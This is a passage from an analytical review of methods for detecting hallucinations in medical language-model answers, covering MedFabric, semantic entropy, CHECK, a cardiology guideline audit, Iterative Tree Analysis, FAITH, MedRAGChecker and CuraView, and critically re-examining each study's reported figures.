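| Negation | Higher mortality "with" head injuries becomes "without" | 10.7% | 58.8% |
| Direction | A "higher" rate of transfusions becomes "lower" | 2.6% | 82.4% |
| Added clause | The answer gains a detail that the evidence lacks | 2.0% | 66.7% |

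Negations were the hardest to catch. The judge can check a wrong number against the right one in the passage, but a flipped negation leaves every medical term in place, so the judge has to interpret the passage's claim about those terms. The figure for changes of direction is based on only about 17 pairs. The detector caught 73% of one-word changes and 60% of changes longer than ten words, so small edits were not harder to find in general.

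Kwok and colleagues then varied the evidence. Each judge saw a question and one answer and labeled the answer correct or fabricated. The scores are macro F1, in percent.

| Evidence | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | 71.1 | 91.3 |
| Top search result | 68.2 | 89.5 |
| None | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| A wrong passage | 35.0 | 47.2 |

GPT-4o scored 91% with gold evidence and 47% with a wrong passage, which is lower than its score without any passage. The paper's summary contrasts the 91% with 35% as if both came from one model, but the 35% is the wrong-passage score of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model.

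No method exceeded about 60% unless the judge received the right passage. On their own, a small reasoning model reached 51.6% and BioMistral-7B, a medical model, only 34.3%. Kwok and colleagues conclude that detection depends on whether the evidence is correct, not on how subtle the error is. But the choice of judge also matters a great deal, since with the same correct evidence BioMistral-7B scored 40.2%, the reasoning model 62.4% and GPT-4o 91.3%.

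Kwok and colleagues write that the judge's score collapses with a wrong passage because the judge relies on the passage and is misled by it. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-4B gave almost every answer the same label. It probably did, since it scored 35.0%, and a judge that gave every answer the same label would score 33.3% because half of the answers in the test are correct. Qwen3-4B may have called every answer fabricated because the passage didn't support any of them. The right verdict in that situation is "unverifiable", which the test did not offer.

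Both extremes in the table are somewhat artificial. The search found the right passage for 93–97% of questions because the collection was small and each question had one closely matching passage. Medical searches in large libraries do far worse, as the Yale team's 22% of relevant passages shows, but no real search returns a wrong passage every time. The scores without evidence are low partly because the researchers kept only fabrications that a GPT-4o judge had preferred to the correct answer. The pairs were also hard for two Qwen judges, which identified the fabrication in both answer orders for 38% and 41% of pairs, compared with 25% by guessing.

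### Human readers and a gate

Three annotators with biomedical training also tried to find the fabrications in 120 of the pairs. They saw the question, a retrieved snippet and both answers with the differences highlighted. Their majority verdict reached a macro F1 of 53.3%, barely better than guessing, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.42. The paper's summary calls them expert clinicians, but its limitations section suggests repeating the test with licensed clinicians.

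The annotators struggled mainly because the snippet often lacked the sentence they needed to decide. When the researchers consulted the full source documents for the 73 disputed pairs, they could confirm 85.8% of the 120 fabrications as real errors. Most of the others were plausible additions that the source neither stated nor contradicted. Without these, the annotators' score rose to 58.5%. GPT-4o scored 89.5% with retrieved passages, so the human result can't be a ceiling for every judge that works from snippets, although Kwok and colleagues treat it as one.

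Kwok and colleagues propose a gate that makes the system abstain when the retrieved evidence looks weak. The gate calculates the cosine similarity between the words of the question and those of the passage, giving rare words more weight. If the similarity is too low, the case goes to a person. They tested the gate on passages that were half gold and half wrong.

| Share of cases answered | Macro F1 on those cases |
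|---|---|
| 100% | 61.0 |
| 76% | 65.7 |
| 60% | 70.7 |
| 50% | 74.2 |

The improvement from 61% to 74% therefore requires leaving half the cases to people. The gate was also unusually easy to build for this test, because the wrong passages were about unrelated subjects. Their average similarity to the question was 0.03, against 0.37 for the right ones. Such a gate can stop passages on the wrong topic, but not passages that are on topic and lack the needed evidence. Passage A in the flecainide example shares most of its words with the question and would pass easily.

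### Evidence that helps and evidence that distracts

Deka and Singh tested judges with passages from a real PubMed search. Their 1,752 claims came from five collections, some close to scientific abstracts and others from public-health news and misinformation. The judge chose among the usual three verdicts. The table gives the average macro F1 of nine trained classifiers and three runs of language models, all of which returned only a verdict.

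| Evidence | Classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Retrieved from PubMed | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Gold evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

The language models almost doubled their score with gold evidence, but barely improved with retrieved passages. For claims whose original source was known, that source was among the first ten search results only 22% of the time. The classifiers did worse with retrieved passages. In three of them, the passages changed the verdict from correct to wrong for about 28% of claims and from wrong to correct for only about 15%.

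When the classifiers were tested without evidence, they saw only the claim, so they must have relied on what they had learned about similar claims in training instead of checking it. This works in a test whose claims resemble the training data, but it gives a doctor no reason to believe the verdict.

To compare retrieved passages with gold evidence, Deka and Singh look at p, the probability that a judge assigns to the correct verdict:

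recovery = (p with retrieved passages − p without evidence) ÷ (p with gold evidence − p without evidence)

If gold evidence raises p from 0.4 to 0.8 and retrieved passages raise it to 0.5, the recovery is 0.25. If the passages instead lower p to 0.3, the recovery is −0.25. The average covers only claims where gold evidence helped, and each value stays between −1 and 1.

| Collection | Recovery, classifiers | Language models' F1 without evidence | Language models' F1 with retrieval |
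|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.676 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 0.435 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | −0.030 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | −0.222 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | −0.378 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

Retrieval helped most with claims that resemble research abstracts and hurt most with PUBHEALTH, whose claims may require news reports or guidelines. Deka and Singh therefore recommend searching PubMed selectively. In a simulation that used retrieved passages only for collections where they had helped, the classifiers scored 0.567, slightly above the 0.547 they scored without evidence. But this rule was derived from the same results used to test it. The type of claim also isn't the only factor, since retrieval hurt the classifiers on HealthFC but helped the language models.

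The study used models from the Gemma, Qwen and Gemini families, not the strongest systems of 2026. People found the outputs hard to assess. Two biotechnology students reviewed 100 of them and agreed little on whether the verdict was correct (kappa 0.265). They agreed on 69 outputs and considered the verdict correct in 13 of these.

### Judging without evidence

If the search finds nothing useful, a checker can compare repeated answers from the same model, since invented details are more likely to change than facts the model has learned. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in some answers and the wrong one, G12D, in others.

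Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this idea into a number. They ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each logically implies the other, so a change of wording doesn't count as disagreement. The semantic entropy of the question x is:

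SE(x) = − sum over the groups c of P(c given x) × ln P(c given x)

P(c given x) is the total probability that the model assigns to answers in group c, scaled so that the groups add up to 1. If those probabilities are unavailable, the share of the ten answers in each group works about as well. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If six answers share one meaning, three share another and one has a third, the entropy is 0.90. Ten answers with different meanings have an entropy of 2.30.

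For a long answer, the method also needs a model to split the text into claims. That model then writes questions that each claim could answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the method measures how much the new answers and the original claim agree.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set from the life sciences, while an entropy that ignores meaning averaged 0.691. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found semantic entropy the strongest uncertainty score overall on clinical questions, so it helps identify wrong answers in medicine too.

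### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and that it doesn't help when a model has learned an error from its training data. A model trained only on the medical writing of 1985 would probably have recommended flecainide all ten times.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to assert confidently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave the same wrong answer ten times in a row for about 12% of its hallucinations on a general-knowledge test.

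*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures in tests of mainly general and financial questions. For 39% of hallucinations on one test and 99% on another, all sampled answers fell into a single group, so semantic entropy was zero. For GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the test.

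The 99% figure probably overstates how often models repeat themselves exactly. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which can be nearly identical for texts that differ in one name or number. The test that produced this figure deliberately used easily confused names. On that test with GPT-5.4, a related measure that uses the degrees of similarity directly instead of grouping answers reached 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the standard method. The answers therefore contained useful differences that the grouping had removed.

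Another sign of uncertainty is the probability a model gives each word as it writes. Pawar and colleagues found that this often helped detect hallucinations when all the answers agreed. But depending on the test, 21–56% of the hallucinations in such cases looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

*DECK* (2026) classifies hallucinations by whether a model repeats them and whether it gives their words a high probability. Hallucinations with both properties escape methods that look for inconsistency or low probability. A second model acting as judge could still catch them, but only if it can answer the question correctly. If no model can, all three methods miss them.

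*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) likewise concludes that existing detectors mostly measure consistency rather than correctness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found in a medical case study that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the models' general performance. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a medical claim is true, though an inconsistent answer is still a good reason to look the claim up.

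### What CHECK's results measure

CHECK combines a database with a classifier that looks for uncertainty. The classifier compares the word probabilities of several models, so it can catch an error that one model makes confidently if the others find it unlikely. If the database contradicts a statement that the classifier accepts, CHECK sends the case to a person, because the model may have learned a false fact. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can't recognize such errors by itself.

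The CHECK paper's main claim is that CHECK reduced the hallucination rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 31% to 0.3%. The researchers asked the model 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials and varied how much information about the trial they gave it beforehand.

| Information given to the model | Factual | Hallucinated | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
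| Full registry record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Structured summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

This comparison shows that a model makes fewer mistakes about a trial when it is given a summary. It doesn't show that a checker found and removed the errors. The judge also assessed answers against the database of summaries, and the same Llama model wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers. For a system with ordinary retrieval, the fairest comparison is between the rate with the registry record, 3.6%, and the rate with the summary, 0.3%.

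The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.95 on the clinical trials and 0.96 on a set of disease descriptions, but these scores may overstate how well it detects hallucinations. Some of the trial answers were written with the summary and were mostly factual. The others were written from the title alone and supplied many of the hallucinations, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell well-informed answers from poorly informed ones. The hallucinations in the disease descriptions were synthetic.

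In a test on realistic medical conversations from HealthBench, GPT-4o rewrote its own responses to include hallucinations, and the researchers treated the originals as factual. The classifier labelled 98.4% of the texts correctly. Even GPT-4o was right 96.2% of the time when the researchers asked it five times whether a text contained a hallucination and took the majority answer. Without evidence, the same model scored only about 60% on MedFabric, where each error was a single changed fact that a judge had already missed. Errors that a model writes on request are probably much easier to find than errors it makes by accident.

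CHECK was useful for deciding which answers needed more work. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning answered 90.9% of MedQA exam questions correctly. When it reasoned 12 times about each question in the 40% that the classifier rated riskiest and took the majority answer, overall accuracy rose to 92.1%.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Naturally occurring errors give a better idea of how a judge performs in practice. The cardiology audit used 160 questions about four European guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. Of the questions, 100 described a patient and 60 asked for facts. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to hedge and answered from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, split the answers into claims and judged them. If it refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times.

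The researchers compared four ways of searching the guidelines. One used large passages, such as a whole table of recommendations. The other three used small passages, such as a single recommendation, and two of them limited the search to the right guideline or the right section. Three runs of each gave 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 checked answers. The researchers then examined every claim the judge had refuted in the first round.

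| Search | Claims flagged | Truly wrong | Precision | Different errors caught, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Fewer than half of the flagged claims (284 of 606) contradicted the guidelines, which was the error the system was meant to detect. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the judge was wrong to flag them. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. If outdated advice counts as hallucination, those 37 might qualify too, which would raise precision to 53%.

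Limiting the search to the right section gave the best results, but it required knowing the section in advance. The researchers knew it because they had written each question from particular sections, but a doctor's question would not always specify one.

The 284 flagged claims contained only 59 different errors, because the same error often appeared in several runs or searches. A single run caught 36–41% of these errors, and three runs together caught 71–80%. Only about 12% of the errors caught with a given search were caught in all three runs. Repeating the check costs less than two cents per answer, but it also adds false alarms.

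These recall figures could be too high or too low. The 59 errors include only those that the judge flagged at least once, and leaving out the errors it always missed raises the figures. But the method section suggests that GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer in each run. If so, some of the errors that a run supposedly missed were not in its answer, and counting them as misses lowers the figures.

### When correction makes an answer worse

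A false alarm does more damage if the system acts on it. The audit traced what happened to the 59 real errors and to 75 other claims that were correct but that the judge wrongly refuted.

| Result | Real errors | Correct claims that the judge refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the verdict | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last attempt | 6 | 8 |
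| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system fixed 38 errors but introduced 15 new ones by changing claims that were correct. A model told to fix a claim that is already correct can only leave it unchanged, make it vaguer or make it wrong.

After rewriting, the judge refuted no claims in 85–95% of cases, but those answers could still contain errors it had missed. Of the claims it still refuted in the final answers, 49 were wrong and 27 were correct. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

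### How many errors remained

The paper concludes that the system reduced hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 wrong claims to 32 final answers with a genuine error, but this compares claims with answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of 5.8.

Even that leaves out the errors that the judge accepted. To estimate their number, an internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. A second judge had disputed 11 of these, and 3 of the 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. Disputed claims made up 11 of the 300 in the larger sample, which gives:

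share of accepted claims that are wrong = (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, this rate gives about 452 missed errors, with a 95% range of 95 to 963. That figure can be compared with the 284 errors the judge caught, because both count a claim once for every search and run in which it appeared. The judge therefore probably missed more errors than it caught. Its recall would be 284 ÷ (284 + 452), or 39%, though the 95% range runs from 23% to 75%.

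| Comparison | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's claim | 284 wrong claims | 32 answers with errors | 89% |
| Wrong claims only | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| With the projected 452 | 736 | 501 | 32% |

The last row assumes that rewriting left the accepted claims unchanged. The reduction would be 62% with the lowest estimate of missed errors and 19% with the highest. The paper reports that 1.7% of final answers contain a genuine error, which is also too low. If each of the 452 errors were in a different answer, 24% of the 1,920 answers would contain one.

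The projection is uncertain because it depends on five errors and one reader. That reader, an internist and one of the paper's three authors, also approved the questions and confirmed the 59 errors. The sample contained only claims the judge had called supported, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the unverifiable claims were wrong.

All five errors were subtle. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170, and another changed a class 2a recommendation to class 1. Numerical changes were among the easiest errors to catch on MedFabric, yet the judge missed these. The paper suggests a separate check that compares numbers and recommendation verbs directly, which would have caught four of the five.

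### A stronger judge on the same claims

The second judge, GPT-5.4, is stronger than GPT-4.1-mini. It reassessed all 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones using the same passages. The two judges agreed on 74.2% of the claims (kappa = 0.505).

GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors and cleared 122 of the 235 claims that the first judge had wrongly refuted. If the system had flagged only claims that both judges refuted, precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but the system would have missed 50 of the real errors. GPT-5.4 also wrongly refuted the other 113 claims, so a better model did not solve the problem. Some of the passages used to check those claims may have been misleading enough to cause any judge that had to rely on them to make the same mistake.

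All these studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026. GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the MedFabric experiments, dates from 2024, and CHECK used it alongside Llama models of a similar age. Current judges would very probably read passages more carefully and know more medicine, so the 60% on MedFabric and the 47% precision in the audit may both be out of date. But they still can't find a refutation in passages that don't contain one. A stronger judge also isn't necessarily independent. In the audit, GPT-5.4 judged answers it had also written, so it could have accepted a false fact it had learned.

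## Checking claims through chains of mechanisms and knowledge graphs

Huang and colleagues at Baichuan propose Iterative Tree Analysis (ITA), a method for checking claims that no passage directly confirms or refutes. ITA breaks such a claim into smaller claims that can be checked against the literature, then uses the verdicts on those to reach a verdict on the original.

### The steps of Iterative Tree Analysis

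ITA works as follows:

1. A fine-tuned model extracts claims from the text and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own.
2. For each claim, a model chooses a source, such as a search engine, a textbook or a medical calculator, and writes a query. It also reads the parent claim, so that the query fits the context.
3. The system ranks the results by relevance and can put scientific sources ahead of advertising.
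4. A judge compares the claim with the results and accepts it, rejects it or labels it unsubstantiated.
5. An accepted or rejected claim needs no further work. For an unsubstantiated claim, a model writes sub-claims, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for each of them until the tree reaches a set limit.
6. The system then works back up the tree. At each level, a model reads the verdicts on the sub-claims, with the reasons for them, and decides about the claim above.

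If v is a claim, R(v) the evidence found for it, and v₁ to vₙ its sub-claims, the rule is:

verdict(v) = judge(v, R(v)), if the judge accepts or rejects v

verdict(v) = consolidate(v, verdict(v₁), …, verdict(vₙ)), otherwise

The sub-claims tend to move to smaller biological scales. A claim about a symptom and a drug may lead to claims about organs and tissues, which may lead to claims about cells, proteins and molecules.

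The consolidating step prompts a language model instead of applying a logical rule that every sub-claim must be true, so the model can accept a claim even if a minor sub-claim fails. But no step tests whether the sub-claims, if true, are enough to prove the claim.

### A tree of true statements

Suppose ITA extracts the conclusion of the flecainide answer as "Flecainide lowers the risk of death in people with extra beats after a heart attack", and the search returns only passages about heart rhythm. The judge labels the claim unsubstantiated, and the tree might grow like this:

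| Position | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Flecainide lowers the risk of death in people with extra beats after a heart attack. | Unsubstantiated, so ITA expands it |
| First branch | People with extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. | Accept |
| Second branch | Flecainide suppresses extra beats. | Unsubstantiated at first, so ITA expands it |
| Below the second branch | Flecainide blocks sodium channels in heart cells. | Accept |
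| Below the second branch | Blocking these channels makes extra beats less likely. | Accept |

On the way back up, the model accepts the second branch. It now has two true statements that support the root, so it will probably accept the root too. Doctors reasoned the same way before the arrhythmia trial. Going deeper into the mechanism would only add more true statements about sodium channels.

The tree lacks the statement that suppressing the beats prevents deaths. Adding it as a branch might not help, because a search could return the studies of beta blockers, which seem to support it. A safer branch would be "In randomized trials, fewer of these patients died on flecainide than on placebo". The search would then target the trial, and the judge would reject the branch. The consolidating model would also have to weight this one rejection above the accepted branches, since an average of the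 verdicts would still favour the drug.

ITA doesn't require such a branch, but a prompt could. One of Deka and Singh's judge prompts tells the model to identify the population, treatment, comparison and outcome in a claim, then appraise the design of the studies before giving a verdict. For the flecainide claim, the comparison would be placebo and the outcome would be death, and a passage about heart rhythm covers neither.

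### The Med-Critics test

Huang and colleagues built a test called Med-Critics from health information published by the US National Institutes of Health. They took passages of 20 to 30 sentences and had a language model list the claims in each. The model then falsified one claim, for instance by distorting an important detail, and wrote two new versions of the passage, one with the original claims and one with the false claim. The test sorts the passages into six categories, including pathophysiology, which covers how diseases develop.

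The table gives accuracy in percent. LongFact, the strongest earlier method on average, searches Google repeatedly for each claim.

| | Passages | FActScore with GPT-4 | LongFact | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered passages | | 73.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Pathophysiology | 330 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 88.9 |
| Medication | 39 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| Diagnosis | 86 | 63.5 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Symptoms | 334 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 86.1 |
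| Treatment | 143 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 87.9 |
| Prevention | 48 | 82.3 | 86.5 | 95.8 |
| Average | | 70.1 | 77.8 | 87.8 |

The averages include the unaltered passages. On the falsified passages alone, ITA averages 86.9% and LongFact 75.8%, so ITA's lead is slightly larger than in the overall averages.

The test hardly measures how well ITA handles the difficulty that led Huang and colleagues to develop it. Each error is in a claim that a model had already extracted from the passage, so a splitter can find every false statement. None of the errors is an unstated assumption or a false inference from true sentences. The medication passages contain fewer than two listed claims each, so an error could be in few places. The original pages are also online, so a checker that searches the web may find the text that the model altered. LongFact has that advantage too, which may partly explain why it beats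 FActScore, whose standard source is Wikipedia.

Three medical experts, who could search the internet, also examined 100 randomly chosen claims that ITA had accepted or rejected. Huang and colleagues describe the agreement between the experts and ITA as high. The sample is small, and if most of the claims were true, even a lenient checker would have agreed with the experts most of the time.

### Better claims or deeper reasoning?

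To find out how much the extraction step contributes, Huang and colleagues kept the tree and changed only the way of extracting claims.

| Extraction method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible claims, as in FActScore | 74.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| The same, with context added | 82.1 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| The same, with prompts adapted to medicine | 88.2 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| ITA's fine-tuned extractor | 89.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |

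Prompting accounts for nearly all of the gain. Adding context raises F1 by 8.2 points and adapting the prompts to medicine by another 6.4, while the fine-tuned extractor adds only 0.8. In the MedScore results, detailed medical instructions also produced far more usable claims than FActScore's method.

The comparison casts doubt on how much the tree helps. With FActScore's style of claims, the full tree reaches an F1 of 73.2, while FActScore has an accuracy of 70.1% without any tree. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so the scores can't be compared exactly, but they make a large effect from the tree alone unlikely. The main text reports no run that keeps ITA's extraction but gives each claim a single ordinary verdict. Without such a run, we can't tell how much of the ten-point lead over LongFact comes from reasoning about mechanisms, and better extraction could explain most of it.

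### Errors that clinicians found

Tests with real errors give much lower scores. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used 540 medical questions with free-text answers in which clinicians had marked false statements about mental health and prenatal care. The checker split the answers into claims with MedScore, fetched ten passages per claim and had GPT-5.4 choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence, or ambiguous (when passages conflicted).

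With the best of four retrievers, the checker refuted only 17% of the errors that clinicians had marked. This recall and an F1 of 8.4% imply that only about 6% of the items it refuted were errors clinicians had marked. Recall rose to 45% when "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also counted as warnings.

On a smaller set that five clinicians had double-checked, precision was 56% and recall was 26%. The smaller set may contain a larger share of errors, or the clinicians may have missed errors in the full set that the checker caught. Using a larger model as the judge did not help. Mistral Small 3, which has 24 billion parameters, had the highest recall on the double-checked set, at 35%.

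The paper concludes that the design itself is at fault, because larger models, more reasoning effort, medical training and web sources all failed to solve the problem. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because each retriever used the claim itself as its query, and the experiments therefore don't show what a tree or a search agent could find with follow-up questions.

One of the paper's examples suits a tree well. A checker might have to compare the claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours with a passage that gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A sub-claim could supply a typical weight of 70 kg, and ITA's calculator would find that 400 mg is 5.7 mg per kilogram, within the range.

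ITA also leaves far fewer claims undecided. GPT-5.4 found no evidence for 8 to 26% of the claims in the double-checked set, depending on the retriever. When ITA checked answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen2.5-72B, it left only 20 of 9,232 claims (0.2%) unsubstantiated. The questions differ and ITA has more sources to search, but a rate this low could also mean that the consolidating step turns missing evidence into definite verdicts, as in the flecainide tree. All four models are now well behind the best, and the errors of current models may be harder to find.

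### Trees and agents in 2026

*ToE* (2026), a general-purpose checker, also builds a tree, but its prompt suggests what the branches should examine. A model splits an unsettled claim into two to four sub-claims, each covering one aspect, such as the main event, a quantity, the credibility of a source or a causal relationship. The sub-claims receive importance weights that add up to 1. A trained network then combines scores for truth and reliability from the bottom of the tree to the top.

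Including "causal relationship" on the list makes the missing link in the flecainide answer more likely to get its own branch, but the weights could still give it too little influence. If two true sub-claims had weights of 0.3 each and the false causal one had 0.4, a simple weighted average would score the whole claim as 60% true. ToE's network doesn't have to average this way, but it would have to learn that one false link can invalidate a conclusion.

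*EAVer* (2026) replaces the separate steps with a single agent, which splits the answer into claims, rates its confidence in each and groups them by the person or thing they are about. It searches for evidence on a group only if its confidence in at least one of the claims is medium or low. One search can then cover several claims, and those about flecainide would probably be grouped together. But if the agent rated its confidence in all of them as high, including a claim that flecainide saves lives, it would not search for the trial.

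Another approach is to give several models different roles. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) uses a panel of a diagnostician, a pharmacist, a general fact-checker and a moderator. The pharmacist checks drug names, doses, routes and interactions. The flecainide answer would get all of these right, and no panel member is specifically assigned to check what happened to patients in trials.

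### FAITH: paths through a medical graph

The methods so far search for text. A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are things such as drugs and diseases, and each link, or edge, is a relation such as "treats" or "causes". A checker can look up a relation in the graph without interpreting a paragraph.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a checker named FAITH. GPT-4o reduces an answer to triples of subject, relation and object. FAITH then finds the subject and object in the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and contains 3.4 million concepts and 23 million relationships. It takes the shortest path between the two and scores the claim:

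score = S ÷ (sum over the links on the path of g ÷ u)

S is the average cosine similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. u measures how closely each link's relation is associated with the claim's relation in the graph. The penalty g makes paths through very general concepts count for less. It is e^(100 × PR), where PR is the PageRank (a measure of centrality in the graph) of the concept the link leads to. For the last link, g is 1.

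Suppose S is 0.9 and u is 0.8 for every link. A direct link between subject and object scores 0.72. A path through one specialized concept, with a PageRank near zero, scores 0.36. If that concept is instead very general, with a PageRank of 0.01, the score falls to 0.19. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

Zhou and colleagues had 20 British clinicians rate answers to 16 exam-style questions. FAITH's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.696, higher than any other automatic method they tried. FAITH was worse at locating errors. When clinicians picked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. That claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring in 83.6% of cases, which is less impressive if the answers contained few claims.

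For causal claims, FAITH has much the same weakness as the tree. A path from flecainide through abnormal heart rhythm to sudden death could contain only true links and still give "flecainide lowers the risk of death" a positive score. The score is negative only if S is negative, and text embeddings rarely give negative similarities, even for opposites. Zhou and colleagues point out that "indication" and "contraindication" mean completely different things, but their score relies on embeddings to tell such relations apart. A simple triple also cannot record the condition "after a heart attack".

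FAITH leaves out any claim whose subject or object it can't find in the graph. If an answer has nine ordinary claims and one dangerous claim about a new drug, its score may therefore depend only on the nine ordinary ones. FAITH also did worse when Zhou and colleagues deleted a fifth of the graph's nodes or added false links.

### MedRAGChecker: text and graph together

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, combine a graph with retrieved passages. They were concerned that a passage reporting only a correlation can look like support for a claim about treatment. Their checker first estimates the probability that the passages support the claim. It then matches the claim to a graph of drugs, genes and diseases and calculates a second score:

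graph score = (1 − α) × plausibility + α × quality of the match

A model called TransE estimates plausibility by representing each entity and relation as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the lists so that the numbers for a drug plus those for "treats" come close to the numbers for a disease it treats. If d is the remaining distance, the plausibility is 1 ÷ (1 + e^d), so even a perfect fit, with d = 0, scores only 0.5. The raw scores cluster in a narrow, low range, so the researchers also tried stretching them to run from 0 to 1, which made the results more stable.

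The checker combines the two scores as log odds, where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

logit(final score) = β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score)

In the paper's example, a model's answer includes the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. This is dangerous because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness, in these children. The retrieved snippet contains a warning about the danger but also describes aspirin as effective against fever, and the text score is 0.93. The graph links aspirin to Reye's syndrome, and the final score drops to 0.20. If the text and graph scores had equal weight, a graph score of 0.10 would only lower the result to 0.55, and reaching 0.20 would take a graph score of about 0.005. The example gives the graph's support as −0.70, a value the formula can't accept, so the example illustrates the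 idea better than the calculation.

Ji and colleagues had people judge safety-related claims for which the graph had changed the decision. The verdicts from text alone matched the human labels 63.4% of the time, and the combined verdicts 69.8%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the sample must include claims for which both versions gave the same label. The annotators had to rely on the passages alone, so their labels can show that the graph corrected a misreading, but not that it supplied knowledge the passages lacked.

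Matching claims to the graph is a weak point. The share of claims for which the graph contained a matching pair ranged from 4% to 88%, depending on the questions and the model that answered them. In a manual check of matched claims, the subject was right in 78% of cases and the object in 76%. Such mistakes can attach a claim to the wrong drug or disease before scoring begins. When the checker can't match a claim, it uses the text score alone.

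GPT-4.1 produced the labels used to train the checker. GPT-4o agreed with 96% of the labels on research questions, but only 32% (kappa 0.13) on questions from a Reddit medical forum. The evaluation is therefore weakest for conversational answers of the kind patients read.

### CuraView: a graph for each patient

*CuraView* builds a separate graph from each patient's hospital records and grades every sentence of a discharge summary against it. Grade E4 means the record contradicts the sentence. Otherwise, the sentence gets E1 for explicit support, E2 for indirect support or E3 for too little support. A statement that the patient has diabetes may get E2 if the patient takes metformin long-term but the record has no diabetes code.

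CuraView looked for errors that a language model had inserted into the summaries, checking 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. Its judge, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, found contradictions with a precision of 0.765 and a recall of 0.909, for an F1 of 0.831. CuraView compares this with 0.639 for a method that retrieves ordinary text, and attributes the improvement to the graph. But the two methods used different judges. When both used Qwen3-Plus, the graph method scored 0.658 on contradictions and unsupported statements together, only 0.019 more than ordinary retrieval. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from training the judge on errors made by the same language model that inserted the test errors.

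CuraView was much worse at naming the kind of error. Its F1 was 0.625 for timing errors but 0.154 for reversed negations and 0.111 for invented facts. The low score for invented facts matters because they were the most common error CuraView reported in 25 summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, wrote without instructions to insert errors. They made up 38 of the 45 reported errors, none of which a physician confirmed.

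Records seldom include the reason something happened. The paper's example is a claim that doctors stopped a drug because kidney function had improved. The record may contain the test results and the date the drug was stopped, but not the reason. The developers acknowledge that CuraView can't reliably tell such a causal claim from a hallucination.

### M-Eval: weighing studies against each other

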